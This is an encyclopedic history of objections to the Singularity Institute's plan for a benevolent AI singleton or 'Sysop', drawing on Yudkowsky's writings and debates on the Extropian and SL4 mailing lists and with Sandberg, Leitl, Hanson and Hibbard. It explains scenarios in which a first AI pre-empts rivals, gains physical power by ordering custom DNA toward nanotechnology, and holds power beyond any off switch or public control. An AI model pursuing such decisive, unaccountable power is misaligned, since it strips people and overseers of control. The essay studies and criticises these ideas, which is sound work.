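# Decentralist objections to a benevolent AI singleton, from the 2000s to 2026

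## The plan for one protective AI, and who its critics were

A benevolent AI singleton is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that holds final power over the world and uses it for people's good. From about 2000, a small group at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), an American non-profit, proposed to build something close to one. Under the plan, a careful team would make the first very capable AI, give it benevolent goals, and let it grow until it could protect everyone from later dangers, including rival AIs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, wrote most of the case for the plan. Its critics included libertarians, democrats, pluralists and the economist Robin Hanson. Some thought no small team could carry it out, some thought no small team should try, and many thought people would be better off with power spread among competitors.

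"Decentralist" is a loose name for these critics. A libertarian who feared any world authority and a democrat who wanted governments to supervise AI research shared little except their opposition to the plan.

### One power at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the term "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he applied it to any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

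Under this definition, a singleton need not be a machine. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent AI that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code could qualify if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton also need not be uniform. It could include many different people pursuing their own aims, as a liberal state does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go unnoticed.

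Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not arise eventually, but he treated whether it would be good, bad or neutral as a separate question. In its favour, he listed problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve among themselves: arms races, a scramble for space that uses up its resources, evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes, and the seizure of a decisive technological lead by one state or clique that then harms or dispossesses the rest. The argument about space drew on a 1998 model by Hanson, who would become the best-known critic of the plan for one protective AI. Bostrom's argument against a singleton was that if it goes bad, the whole civilization does too.

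The alternative is a multipolar outcome, a future in which many AIs, firms or states hold power and none can dictate to the rest.

### The argument for getting there first

SIAI published the plan's founding text, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), as a near-book-length design study. He restated the strategic case, more soberly, in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Put in order, the steps are these:

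1. Dangerous technologies, AI among them, will come within reach of many people.
2. An AI that can redesign itself may pass from modest to far superhuman ability very fast.
3. The first AI to do so will be able to stop rivals from arising.
4. Nobody will be able to control that AI from outside, so its values settle the outcome for everyone.
5. A careful team should therefore build a benevolent one before anyone builds another kind.

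Steps 1 to 4 are predictions and step 5 is advice. Even if the predictions are correct, the advice is sound only if the team has a fair chance of getting the values right, trying is better than the alternatives, and the team has some standing to try.

Yudkowsky expected AI to spread because computing was getting cheaper. As computers improve, he argued, building an AI takes less understanding, but making it benevolent takes as much as before. Delay therefore favours people who can build an AI but cannot make it benevolent. He estimated roughly that once brute computing power was plentiful enough for a project to win by cutting corners, humanity might survive a race among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred. He also did not expect regulators to contain AI as they had nuclear weapons. Governments can track plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw materials for AI, he wrote in Bostrom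 and Cirkovic's volume, were already in every wristwatch and dishwasher, and only the knowledge of how to build it was missing.

**Speed.** Recursive self-improvement means that an AI's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, said the institute's purpose was to reduce that risk. Yudkowsky explained the dynamics by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new fissions that the neutrons from one fission cause. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, at which the reaction doubles about every 1,200 generations of neutrons. Each generation lasted about a tenth of a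 second, so doubling took about two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons come out with a delay. If no neutrons had been delayed, the same *k* would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

Let *k* be the number of further improvements that one self-improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement leads on average to 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,670, in all, and then the process stops. If *k* is 1.0006, the process may never stop. Programmers who add skill to an AI slowly and steadily could push *k* past 1 without noticing anything special beforehand.

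The comparison does establish that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. It does much less to show that AI will behave this way. In a reactor *k* stays put long enough for the doublings to pile up, whereas an AI might use up its easy improvements first, and Yudkowsky offered no estimate of *k* for software. He admitted as much in his own fashion: he declined to give narrow confidence intervals, and he assumed large jumps partly because that was the cautious assumption for someone designing an AI. (It is not obviously the cautious assumption for someone deciding whether to enter a race.)

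This kind of growth is usually called a local takeoff, or "foom", when it happens in a single project's AI and leaves the rest of the world behind. In a global takeoff, the gains spread through the economy as they occur, and no single project gets far ahead.

To pre-empt rivals, an AI with a large lead must first turn that lead into power over the physical world. In 2001 Yudkowsky suggested that an AI that could work out how proteins fold could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory, have another turn it into protein, and work up from there to molecular machinery. In the 2008 chapter he called the general pattern a first-mover effect and gave *Homo sapiens* as the precedent, because it differed only slightly from related species but developed technology a little earlier and ended up with all of it.

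Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay so as it grows more capable. An AI does not qualify if it behaves well because it is still weak, because its makers have given it false beliefs, or because someone holds an off switch. He argued that a much smarter machine would overcome all of these constraints, so the AI must not want to do harm in the first place. He also denied that power would corrupt it, arguing that people abuse power because evolution gave them specific habits of doing so, which a designed mind need not have.

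In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky revised his view of what a benevolent AI should aim at. He proposed that it act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

The last step in Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic is the recommendation. He considered it acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendliness, or to succeed at both, but not to succeed at AI and fail at Friendliness. He concluded that someone had to solve Friendliness before anyone solved AI, and he thought a focused project was the most practical way, since raising a hundred million dollars is much easier than changing world politics. If sharp jumps in intelligence failed to appear, the effort could shift to making most AIs Friendly instead of only the first.

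### Who argued, and where

The dispute began among acquaintances on two mailing lists. The Extropians were technology-minded libertarians, and their list was one of the few places around 2000 where anyone discussed superhuman AI as a practical matter. Yudkowsky had set up SL4, a smaller list, for people who already took the prospect seriously. Many people read both lists, and the early quarrel on them was over the "Sysop", an AI that would run the solar system's matter roughly as an operating system runs a computer. In June 2006, Yudkowsky sent drafts of his book chapters to SL4, the Extropians and several other transhumanist lists at once.

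Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was among those who answered. The draft had cited his 2001 article on superintelligent machines as an example of technical failure. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, countered that Yudkowsky had mistaken reinforcement learning, a general way of separating an AI's motives from its means, for one particular algorithm. He disagreed more deeply with the institute on a political question, whether the public should control such machines. Hanson, who taught economics at George Mason University, made his case in a long exchange of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. The institute, by then renamed MIRI, later collected the posts as Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In the chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky thanks Hibbard and Hanson for their comments, along with Ben Goertzel, an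 AI developer whose praise had opened *Creating Friendly AI*.

### Could not, and should not

Critics of the plan made two distinct claims, that a small team could not do what SIAI proposed and that it should not. Hanson's main argument was of the first kind. Hibbard made the second kind of objection. He expected machines of enormous power and worried about who would direct them, a concern that grows stronger the more feasible the plan looks. A critic who makes both claims has to explain why a hopeless project is worth opposing. One reason is that other people may react to the attempt whether or not it would have worked.

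Objections to *feasibility* dispute steps 2 and 3. If improvement depends on many small contributions from a large community, no project can get far enough ahead to shut the others out, and the question of what its AI values becomes much less urgent. These objections do not dispute step 1. A world where dangerous technology spreads and no protector is possible may be worse than the one SIAI imagined, so a feasibility critic still needs to explain how people would cope. Hanson offered a partial answer in his exchange with Yudkowsky. He listed things that narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, such as shared standards, information leaks, and firms that own stakes in one another, and advised anyone afraid of a single winner to promote them. Yudkowsky largely accepted the list but rejected the idea that a winner must be a bully, since a mind more powerful than all others could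 still leave people alone.

Critics who questioned the team's *right to act* could accept all four predictions and still reject the advice. They argued that if one AI's values will bind everybody, everybody has a claim to a say in them. *Creating Friendly AI* is weakest here, because its argument is about competence and these critics were asking about authority, which even a very able team can lack. Yudkowsky opposed handing the problem to Congress or to a board of eminent scientists because a board helps only if some leading project is less competent than the board. He preferred to trust that the brightest researchers would be running the most advanced projects.

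Other critics feared the attempt itself. The plan allows one try, and a mistake in the first AI's goals would be as permanent as a success. It also creates a race, and being careful takes time. Yudkowsky wanted a growing AI to pause so that its programmers could check it, but he added that a project with a shorter lead over its rivals could spend less time on this. His own history gives the critics some support. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled that even after he had begun to consider Friendly AI, he did not emotionally believe that failure was possible. Bostrom warned that trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power could be costly and risky, and he noted that trying to prevent one could be as well.

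The remaining objection is that competition has benefits that no single protector can replace. Bostrom, who was not hostile to singletons, stated it well. When one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others overtake it, its people emigrate, foreign inventions reach it, and reformers can cite better-run neighbours as examples. None of this happens in a bad singleton. A good one might keep a variety of societies within itself as insurance, but the choice would be its own.

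Yudkowsky answered by comparing new AIs to cards drawn from a deck. If each can set up its own independent domain, most may be harmless, but sooner or later one will be the ace of spades, an aggressor that takes over everyone it can reach. The arithmetic supports him: if each new AI has an independent one per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of having none is 37 per cent with a hundred AIs and less than one per cent with five hundred. But the argument also assumes that a single aggressor could prevail however many others opposed it. Human societies have lived with aggressors for a long time because their neighbours could usually combine to contain them. Whether AIs could do the same depends largely on how far ahead one of them can get, so the defence of competition again depends on the question of takeoff.

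Yudkowsky had foreseen several of these complaints. *Creating Friendly AI* lists the claims that no one entity can be trusted with power, that it is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket, and that imposing any single moral rule is unacceptable. He classed all three as factual statements. If they were true, he wrote, a Friendly AI would have to leave many independent civilizations standing, and the decision did not belong to the programmers. This is a fair reply to the claim about safety, which evidence could settle, but a poor one to the claim about moral rules, which is not factual in any ordinary sense. It also comes too late for anyone who objects to the team, because the AI can consider that objection only after the team has built it.

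## The Sysop dispute on the Extropian and SL4 mailing lists, 2000 to 2002

The Sysop AI took its name from the "system operator" of a shared computer, the person who decides what each user may do on it. By March 2000 a correspondent called "sayke" had likened rule by such an AI to a theocracy and doubted that it would be stable, or even possible. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, replied that nobody fully controls anything already, including neurons, and that staying in control means using whichever tool is most likely to work. A message in the same thread put the chance of a "Sysop Mind" working at 30 per cent or more. It put the chance of uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) working for any given person without a Sysop at no more than 0.1 per cent. Its writer hoped to bring all the major Extropians to agree, but they did not.

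### How the Sysop would work

*Creating Friendly AI* contains the fullest description of the Sysop. Yudkowsky started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most humans have become software and live in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds. The polises leave one another in peace, but Yudkowsky thought Egan had avoided the hard question of why they would. If weapons outrun defences, one aggressor is enough to ruin everybody. Yudkowsky thought the opposite case was worse, because strong defences would protect a "hell polis", whose rulers could create trillions of victims and torture them while nobody outside could break in. He saw the Sysop, a single operating system underneath all the communities, as a solution to both problems.

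Yudkowsky also sketched how the Sysop might come about after a fast takeoff. The AI would take the quickest route to nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), turn itself into the Sysop or build one, and send tiny machines across the Earth. Everyone then alive could stay on Earth or upload, and each person who left would get a six-billionth of the solar system. Software people could copy themselves in moments, so anyone who made a new citizen might have to give the newcomer enough matter and computing power to live on. He warned that all of this could be as wrong as a guess made a million years ago.

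The Sysop would resemble the layer of a computer that programs must go through to reach the hardware. People would own their "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. But they would control it through the Sysop's programming interface, which would return an error if they tried to violate another citizen's rights, according to a message by Yudkowsky quoted in Worley's *Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001). In an example from *Creating Friendly AI*, a man who disliked interference could do as he pleased with any mass he controlled, and the interface could be invisible to him, until he tried to turn the mass into a laser aimed at somebody's house. The Sysop would also stop anyone from creating a conscious being in order to abuse it. Yudkowsky expected it to keep an unobtrusive presence among people who stayed on Earth too, if only to prevent someone from using a home computer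 to make an AI that could suffer.

Yudkowsky issued a "Standing Challenge" to critics who said that a Sysop would take away their freedom. He asked them to name one concrete thing that they should be able to do and that a Sysop would prevent. "Having nanobots fully under my control" did not count, because he wanted to know what they would do with the nanobots. Bradbury (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, gave the example of manufacturing a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours and have a built-in memory of agreeing to it. Yudkowsky (2001) replied under the same subject line that this was probably child abuse, but he was not sure. He wrote that it might be acceptable to borrow a copy of a woman who had freely decided that she did not mind being copied, altered and erased for another person's happiness. Another correspondent, Justin Corwin, wanted to run roughly human-level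 minds in a game-theory experiment that would hurt most of them and delete them all. In another message that evening, Yudkowsky (2001) told him to model them too coarsely for any to become a person.

Both cases are lurid, but they name concrete things that a Sysop might forbid. They fail as answers only because the challenge contains the word "should". If the Sysop is right to forbid something, nobody should be able to do it, so the only possible answer is something the Sysop would be wrong to forbid. A correspondent called Emlyn objected that nobody on the list knew what the Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how far one expected the Sysop to make such decisions correctly.

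### Could any ruler know enough?

Eugen Leitl, a persistent critic, doubted that anyone could have grounds for such an expectation. In *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Leitl (2000) complained that the Sysop's supporters would save people from a death by a thousand cuts by sending them into the maw of a Behemoth. He asked how Yudkowsky could predict the AI's growth over many orders of magnitude, and how many operations it would need to sample every path that society might take. In *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Yudkowsky (2000) answered that he proposed no formal predictions. He argued that anyone can tell a skyscraper from a hut without being able to predict the skyscraper's molecules, and that people cross roads without calculating the long-term consequences. That is a fair answer to a demand for exact prediction. But a ruler would need to know much more than a pedestrian to keep everyone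 safe from everyone else, and Yudkowsky's answer leaves open how much more.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist, took up that question on 3 August 2001. "Enlightened despots make bad rulers because they cannot exist", Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, wrote. A despot who wants to rule well needs accurate information about what everybody prefers, and no human can get it. Replacing the human with an AI does not remove the difficulty, because the AI would have to handle about as much information as the whole society processes. It would therefore be a sizeable part of that society, and would itself produce more to analyse. Whenever anything else in society became more complex, the ruler would have to become more complex to stay ahead. Either growth has a ceiling, he concluded, or society ends up inside an ever larger system that spends most of its resources monitoring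 itself. (Economists had long made a similar case against central planning.)

Brian Atkins (2001) replied for SIAI the same day in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*. He thought the Sysop need only be as intelligent as the most intelligent being under its protection. It would have to analyse each new thing once and would then store the "recipe", and it could send copies of itself to new places as society spread. He expected the cost to be fairly steady, like that of electricity or government.

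Neither man gave figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the Sysop must check every pair of agents for possible harm. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand form 1,999,000. Doubling the population roughly quadruples the work, so the checking will eventually exceed any fixed share of society's resources. But suppose all those pairs have only 10,000 different kinds of dealings. The Sysop then works out 10,000 recipes, and the second thousand agents require no new analysis unless they do something new. Recognizing which recipe fits still takes effort each time, though much less. Most pairs also never meet. If each agent deals with a hundred others, doubling the population only doubles the number of pairs to watch.

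So Atkins is right if most interactions repeat. They may not in the society Sandberg's intended readers wanted, where technology and culture would keep growing without limit and much of what happened would be new. Atkins also set the Sysop's required intelligence too low. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, had pointed out in March that the Sysop would need to out-think any group of its clients who might conspire, and twenty agents can form more than a million groups.

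Sandberg's final step, the society that mostly monitors itself, also assumes that the monitor must be monitored. If monitoring any amount of processing takes a fraction *f* of that amount, the total overhead is *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + …, or *f*/(1 − *f*) times the society's own processing. For an *f* of 0.1, the overhead is 11 per cent of the society's processing. For 0.5 it equals the society's processing, and for 0.9 it is nine times as large. Sandberg's estimate that the ruler would handle information on the scale of the whole society implies a high *f*, and Atkins's comparison with electricity implies a low one. Neither gave evidence for his figure, so Sandberg showed that the overhead could be ruinous but not, as he claimed, that it must be.

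Sandberg's other argument was about threats that nobody can identify beforehand. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can answer every case in a finite number of steps. The classic example, from Alan Turing, is whether a given computer program will ever stop. Sandberg thought some dangers were probably like this, in which case a Sysop would have to either confine people to the technology and culture it could check or let in risks it could not assess. Atkins asked for an example and replied that the Sysop could simulate whatever it came across, unless it was bigger than the Sysop. This does not fully answer the objection, because running a program for a while does not always show what it will do later, which is what Turing's result is about.

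Yudkowsky's interface suggests a better defence, which is that a guard able to stop a laser from firing does not need to predict whether the owner will fire it. This works for harms with a recognizable last step, but a slow poison may not have one, and neither may a new idea that leads people to ruin over a century.

Half a year later the list was discussing a passage from the novel *Ventus*, in which an AI arranges the meetings of trillions of people so that they avoid serious conflict. Sandberg (2002), in *Re: Ventus quote*, added that such an AI would have to solve a huge optimization problem in real time. If it prevented every bad encounter, it might steer society into a far worse position later, because some small clashes prevent larger ones. A good host can manage these interactions at a party, but Sandberg did not think it obvious that the skill scales up.

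### Enforcement without exceptions

Sandberg had no objection to the AI if people could ignore it. If it overrode their free choices, he thought there were clearly ethical problems, except to a utilitarian, who would ask only whether the system produced the most welfare.

Gordon Worley objected to the Sysop on grounds of ownership. He complained that it would tell him what he could not do with computronium made by his own nanobots, and he blamed most of history's troubles on people who control resources that belong to others. He was also an anarchist, and he expected superintelligence to remove the usual objection that people are too stupid and too slow for anarchy to work. He preferred living free at the risk of destruction to living safely in a cage. But ownership does not ordinarily include a right to use one's property against other people, and the Sysop would prevent only that if it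 worked as described. Nor can one person make Worley's choice alone, since accepting a risk of general destruction and choosing the cage both commit everyone else too.

Leitl made the moral objection most plainly in June 2002. He was troubled more by how an AI in control of all hardware would enforce its rules than by the exact rules. "Absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil", he wrote, whatever the character of the ruler. He also thought that human morality works because people keep adjusting it among themselves, and that a fixed consensus imposed by force would stagnate. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, quoted him and asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil, since they constrain everyone absolutely and nobody resents them. He saw no moral difference between a gun that will not fire at an unwilling victim and a gun whose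 owner faces life in prison for shooting one, except that the first works better and involves no threats. He did call tampering with people's thoughts "entirely evil". On stagnation, he said that a Friendly AI would learn the process by which people improve their moral views, and would not freeze the views they held at the time.

The comparison with physics weakens one part of the objection. If people simply dislike being unable to do something, it makes no difference whether the barrier is natural or artificial. But a Sysop would have to make judgments, which physical law never does. It would have to decide, for example, whether Bradbury's girlfriend had consented, a case Yudkowsky himself could not settle. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, an SL4 message he forwarded to the Extropians, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that a superintelligence's motives could be as solid and impartial as physical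 law. But unlike the laws of physics, a superintelligence's motives had never been tested.

Yudkowsky used slavery as his example, asking why it would be evil to outlaw it effectively, at the level of hardware, when modern societies already outlaw it imperfectly. But slavery also provides an argument against perfect enforcement. In 1850, US law required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, and many of them stayed free because others broke that law. A perfect enforcer of that law would have sent them all back. Yudkowsky could reply that a Friendly AI would have seen that the law was wrong. If so, the case for perfect enforcement depends entirely on a ruler with better moral judgement than its subjects, and people who doubt they will get one have good reason to want enforcement that sometimes fails.

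Some supporters wanted the Sysop's enforcement without a mind behind it. In Worley's "Unix Scenario", named after the operating system, the highest authority is an unconscious process that simply disallows certain actions. Yudkowsky thought this version was less likely but easier for people to accept, because they have learned to fear minds but not mechanisms.

The idea of automatic law enforcement predated the Sysop. Sandberg remarked that an article about "nanarchy" in *Extropy*, the movement's magazine, had already covered much of the same ground. He gave no author or date, and Atkins, who did not think he had seen it, asked for a link. *Nanarchy*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the shared science-fiction setting Orion's Arm, defines the term as government and policing by nanomachines or robots without human control, usually set up on purpose for security or to prevent accidents. The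 encyclopedia credits Sandberg's glossary of transhumanist terms for a neighbouring entry. In its definition, the machines stop anyone from overthrowing them or changing their programming "outside of allowed channels". This implies that people could change the programming through allowed channels, whereas under the Sysop they could change a rule only by persuading the AI.

The same gap weakens Atkins's favourite comparison, between the Sysop and the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things from happening without limiting what people build on top of it. But Americans have amended their constitution 27 times, once to abolish slavery, and the people who enforce it can refuse an order or lose an election.

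### Drift and the right to leave

Jim Fehlinger accepted the Standing Challenge in March 2001, saying he could at least think of a reason to be nervous. He reasoned that the Sysop must keep enhancing itself, perhaps forever, to stay ahead of clients who keep growing, and that it might change in unforeseen ways. It would also be less free than its clients in one respect, because it would have to keep protecting them all that time. He compared the strain with whatever sent HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "round the bend". He also asked whether one person could split off a private universe and never deal with the Sysop again, whether two friends could leave together, and whether all the clients could unanimously agree to abandon it.

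In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that a Sysop would be a Friendly superintelligence that had decided this arrangement was best. If some catastrophe broke the arrangement, it would change its mind and stop being a Sysop. Anyone who wished could then leave in a "lifeboat", free of the Sysop. Torture might return to the universe, but the scenario assumed that the alternative was extinction. Yudkowsky quoted Fehlinger's three questions at the end of the message without writing a reply beneath them.

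Yudkowsky had discussed leaving in ordinary times in a message to Corwin thirteen minutes earlier. Corwin had asked why he could not simply run from the Sysop's space. Yudkowsky replied that Corwin's starship, and probably Corwin himself, would be made of matter from the solar system, all of it under the Sysop's control. Anything he built at Alpha Centauri would also be under its control, though he would notice nothing until he tried to hurt somebody. So people could travel wherever they liked but would remain under the Sysop's control. This follows from the worry about hell polises, because a colony that really escaped could create and torment as many victims as it wished. The Sysop therefore could not grant a real right of exit without giving up one of the two reasons for having a Sysop.

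The answer about drift is weaker. An AI whose goals are intact will notice that its policy has failed and choose another. But Fehlinger was asking about an AI whose goals or judgement had changed, and such an AI would use the changed goals to decide whether anything was wrong. Leitl had raised a related difficulty in 2000, when he asked how one mind spread over light years could settle anything, and what its parts would do about a decision they disliked. Yudkowsky thought the parts were no more likely to disagree about their aims than about the laws of arithmetic. But even at the nearest star, a copy would wait more than eight years for an answer from home, and meanwhile it would have to judge cases like Bradbury's, which are much less clear than arithmetic.

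Sandberg noted that a Sysop searching for threats may run into one that destroys it. Everyone could then die with it, because it had not let people scatter widely enough for some to survive. Atkins replied that the Sysop would warn everyone it could, but a warning only helps people who have somewhere else to go. If every habitat runs on the Sysop's matter, a fault in the Sysop affects all of them, however far apart they are.

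### What other stable state?

Atkins repeatedly asked the critics what they would do instead. He had written that one disaster would be enough to wipe everyone out, and he asked for any stable state other than a Sysop or total death. He would not accept "gambling" as an alternative. He told Sandberg that humanity's survival of nuclear weapons so far did not guarantee its survival once six billion individuals each had far greater powers.

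Sandberg answered that "stable states are dead states". He proposed a society in a "self-organised critical state", always growing and changing, in which disasters happen but countermeasures also emerge. He granted that this was messy and hard to analyse, and thought that simple schemes such as the Sysop had an unfair advantage because people grasp them easily. Self-organised criticality is a term from physics, and the standard example is a sandpile that grows grain by grain and sheds avalanches of every size. Most of the avalanches are small, but occasionally one crosses the whole pile, and a disaster on that scale would leave nobody to devise a countermeasure. His proposal therefore needs society to spread faster than its worst accidents, which may be possible across many star systems but is much harder on one planet.

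Other critics proposed rougher alternatives. Alex Bokov favoured an "EarthWeb", a collective intelligence in place of a single AI. He conceded that it would be less capable but thought it would be easier to achieve, friendly to human goals by definition, and possibly sufficient to prevent a runaway disaster. Samantha Atkins (2000), in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, quoted the proposal and Yudkowsky's reply that the EarthWeb would be only as friendly as it was smart. Leitl wanted people to upload first and hold AI back until they had. By Yudkowsky's account, Leitl had once suggested that a small group of uploads refrain from making themselves smarter, scan a few million other people, scatter them around the solar system and only then lift that restriction. Leitl later said that this was only a sample scenario and that he had no specific one. Yudkowsky answered that slowing AI down would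 slow universities before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states.

Jeff Bone questioned whether total safety was a sensible aim. In *Re: Sysop yet again*, posted to SL4 on 7 December 2001, Bone (2001) recalled an actuary's estimate that people free of disease, old age and violence would still live only about 600 years on average, because accidents would kill them. Over an endless future, a fatal event becomes almost certain, so a guardian told to eliminate risk has no natural stopping point. Brian Atkins had said that preventing even 10 per cent of bad things would be worthwhile, and that a Sysop was meant to create the most perfect universe possible. Bone replied that people might never agree on what that meant. Writing three months after the attacks of 11 September, he could point to liberties already being curtailed for the sake of security. Even so, he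 told Atkins that he hoped the institute would succeed and that its plan offered the best chance available.

The critics never produced a detailed alternative to the Sysop, which counts against them if the only other option was extinction. Atkins told Sandberg he was eager to find a better solution but had not yet seen one. Sandberg doubted that people had to choose between the Sysop and extinction. That dilemma depends on two assumptions he called debatable: that certain technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating, and that the only way to handle them is to let as few beings as possible use them. Nobody on either list had evidence that could settle either assumption.

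### A new name, and a prediction

Sandberg had also warned that the Sysop would help the movement's enemies, who could say that transhumanists wanted "a computer to rule the world". Atkins replied that SIAI had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier, and that "the new meme is 'Transition Guide'". This is the first documented change in how the institute described its plan, though it rests on Atkins's word. *Creating Friendly AI*, from the same year, still has a section headed "The Sysop Scenario", directly after one on the Transition Guide.

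That text also shows that the two terms mean different things. Yudkowsky defined a Transition Guide as a Friendly AI, already more intelligent than any human, that could affect the world in ways no group of humans could. Provided that power corrupts only humans, he saw no good reason why it should not race at full speed to superintelligence and the greatest material power it could get. He thought it would then probably set up a Sysop. The new term therefore described an earlier stage of the same sequence, while the critics objected to the Sysop at the end. The novelist Damien Broderick tried out "Custodian", "Protector" and "Steward" as softer labels, but found that the idea "remains rather offensive however it's parsed". Yudkowsky replied that such words bring human politics into a discussion of something that is not human, and that argument should begin from a morally neutral term.

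The second change was more substantial. In September 2000, Yudkowsky had written that building a Sysop, instructed to be friendly while preserving individual rights, was the best he could attempt. By March 2001, he was telling Fehlinger that the Sysop was only his prediction of what a Friendly AI would choose, "*not* intrinsic to Friendliness", and that the AI would notice if it proved unnecessary. In December he repeated that it was a prediction, not a decision, and Atkins assured Bone that SIAI "is not about building a Sysop". By June 2002, Yudkowsky had stopped discussing the scenario and wished he had never raised "the damn subject", because it kept people from understanding the principles of Friendly AI.

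Yudkowsky's supporters had not always kept the two apart. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated guide for newcomers to the movement, named Friendly AI as the best protection against an evil AI and the Sysop as the next protection. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), by a writer who uses the name Axio, recalls a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001 where five people heard Yudkowsky propose building a global Sysop with absolute control, and pushed back hard but in good humour. This is one attendee's memory after more than twenty years, in a piece arguing that Yudkowsky has always been an absolutist, so it may be a better record of what the audience took him to mean than of what he said.

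Calling the Sysop a prediction does help against Sandberg's information argument, which is about facts. If he was right that a Sysop would cap growth or swallow society, a competent Friendly AI could work that out and choose something else. Bone found even this too convenient. He complained that if a Friendly AI is by definition one that chooses only what is worth the risk, then the assurance is a tautology and gives no reason to believe that anyone can build one.

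It helps much less against Leitl. Yudkowsky told him that a Friendly AI need not become a singleton, but that the team must build one able to serve as a singleton if necessary. The AI would therefore hold that power even if it never used it, and Leitl objected to anyone holding it. Leitl answered that creating the entity that makes the decision is itself a decision. Yudkowsky replied that it was not one in which he exerted "undue influence", since the programmers would have no more say over the AI's values than anybody else. That reply describes how the AI would treat people once it existed, but a handful of programmers would still make the choice to create it. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) made the related objection that the institute failed to see how much safe AI depends on the political process.

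## Who should decide: democratic and anti-authoritarian objections, 2003 to 2008

On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard sent a critique of the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI to SL4 and a second mailing list, for AI developers. Leitl and Worley had wanted nobody in control, but Hibbard, who was not a libertarian, wanted the public to be. He thought elected governments should make the final decision about what superintelligent machines would value.

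### Hibbard's case for public control

Hibbard reasoned that such machines would upset every existing power relation, and that people with wealth and power would try to steer the change to keep what they had. Individual researchers might make the discoveries and want them to serve everyone, but large organizations would get them by reading, buying or seizing them. The most powerful AIs would therefore run on those organizations' five-billion-dollar computers, not on a researcher's five-thousand-dollar desktop. Corporations would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. Since the public usually defends itself against such interests through mass movements and elections, Hibbard wanted a movement strong enough to force regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development.

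Hibbard found the opposite attitude in *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Two of Hibbard's more technical complaints made the same political point. The guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without strictly defining them, so a wealthy builder could define them to suit itself. They also defined Friendliness in a way that only a superintelligence could work out, after studying most of humanity in depth. Until then, the programmers or their employers would choose the values used to train it.

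### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky replied within a day. He agreed that individuals' good intentions are unreliable and said the same of governments, adding that few people want to destroy the world on purpose. His main answer was "There is nothing to fight over", and the argument behind it has four steps:

1. Giving an AI any chosen set of values takes a very deep understanding of how moral judgement works.
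2. Anyone who has that understanding could just as well give the AI values that represent the whole species, by a fair method.
3. Such a person would not use it for anything as "small and mean" as profit or power.
4. Anyone who lacks it will get an AI that does something other than what they asked, and will die with everyone else.

Yudkowsky argued that people who fight over an AI's values are fighting over who gets to commit suicide. He also saw no hope of forcing Friendliness on a builder who opposed it, and he knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written them.

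The first and last steps are technical claims and may be true. The second assumes that people will agree on which method is fair. The third is a claim about character, and Hibbard had already rejected it when he wrote that history shows the danger of trusting individuals. Most of the physicists who best understood nuclear fission in 1942 went to work on bombs for their governments.

Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, among them that AIs are ordinary tools, that everyone's AIs improve at about the same rate, and that officials can tell whether a design is safe by inspecting it. Hibbard denied several of them. He wrote that he had never said safe AI would be easy, though he doubted that anyone could keep the essential algorithms secret from powerful organizations. He did defend the assumption about inspection, on the grounds that government workers already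 inspect nuclear reactors. He added that Americans, worried about safety, had decided through the democratic process to stop building new nuclear plants. But reactor inspectors can rely on a settled theory of how reactors fail, and nobody had such a theory of AI motives. Hibbard's example of the public stopping a technology is also hard to reconcile with his own forecast that nobody could stop AI.

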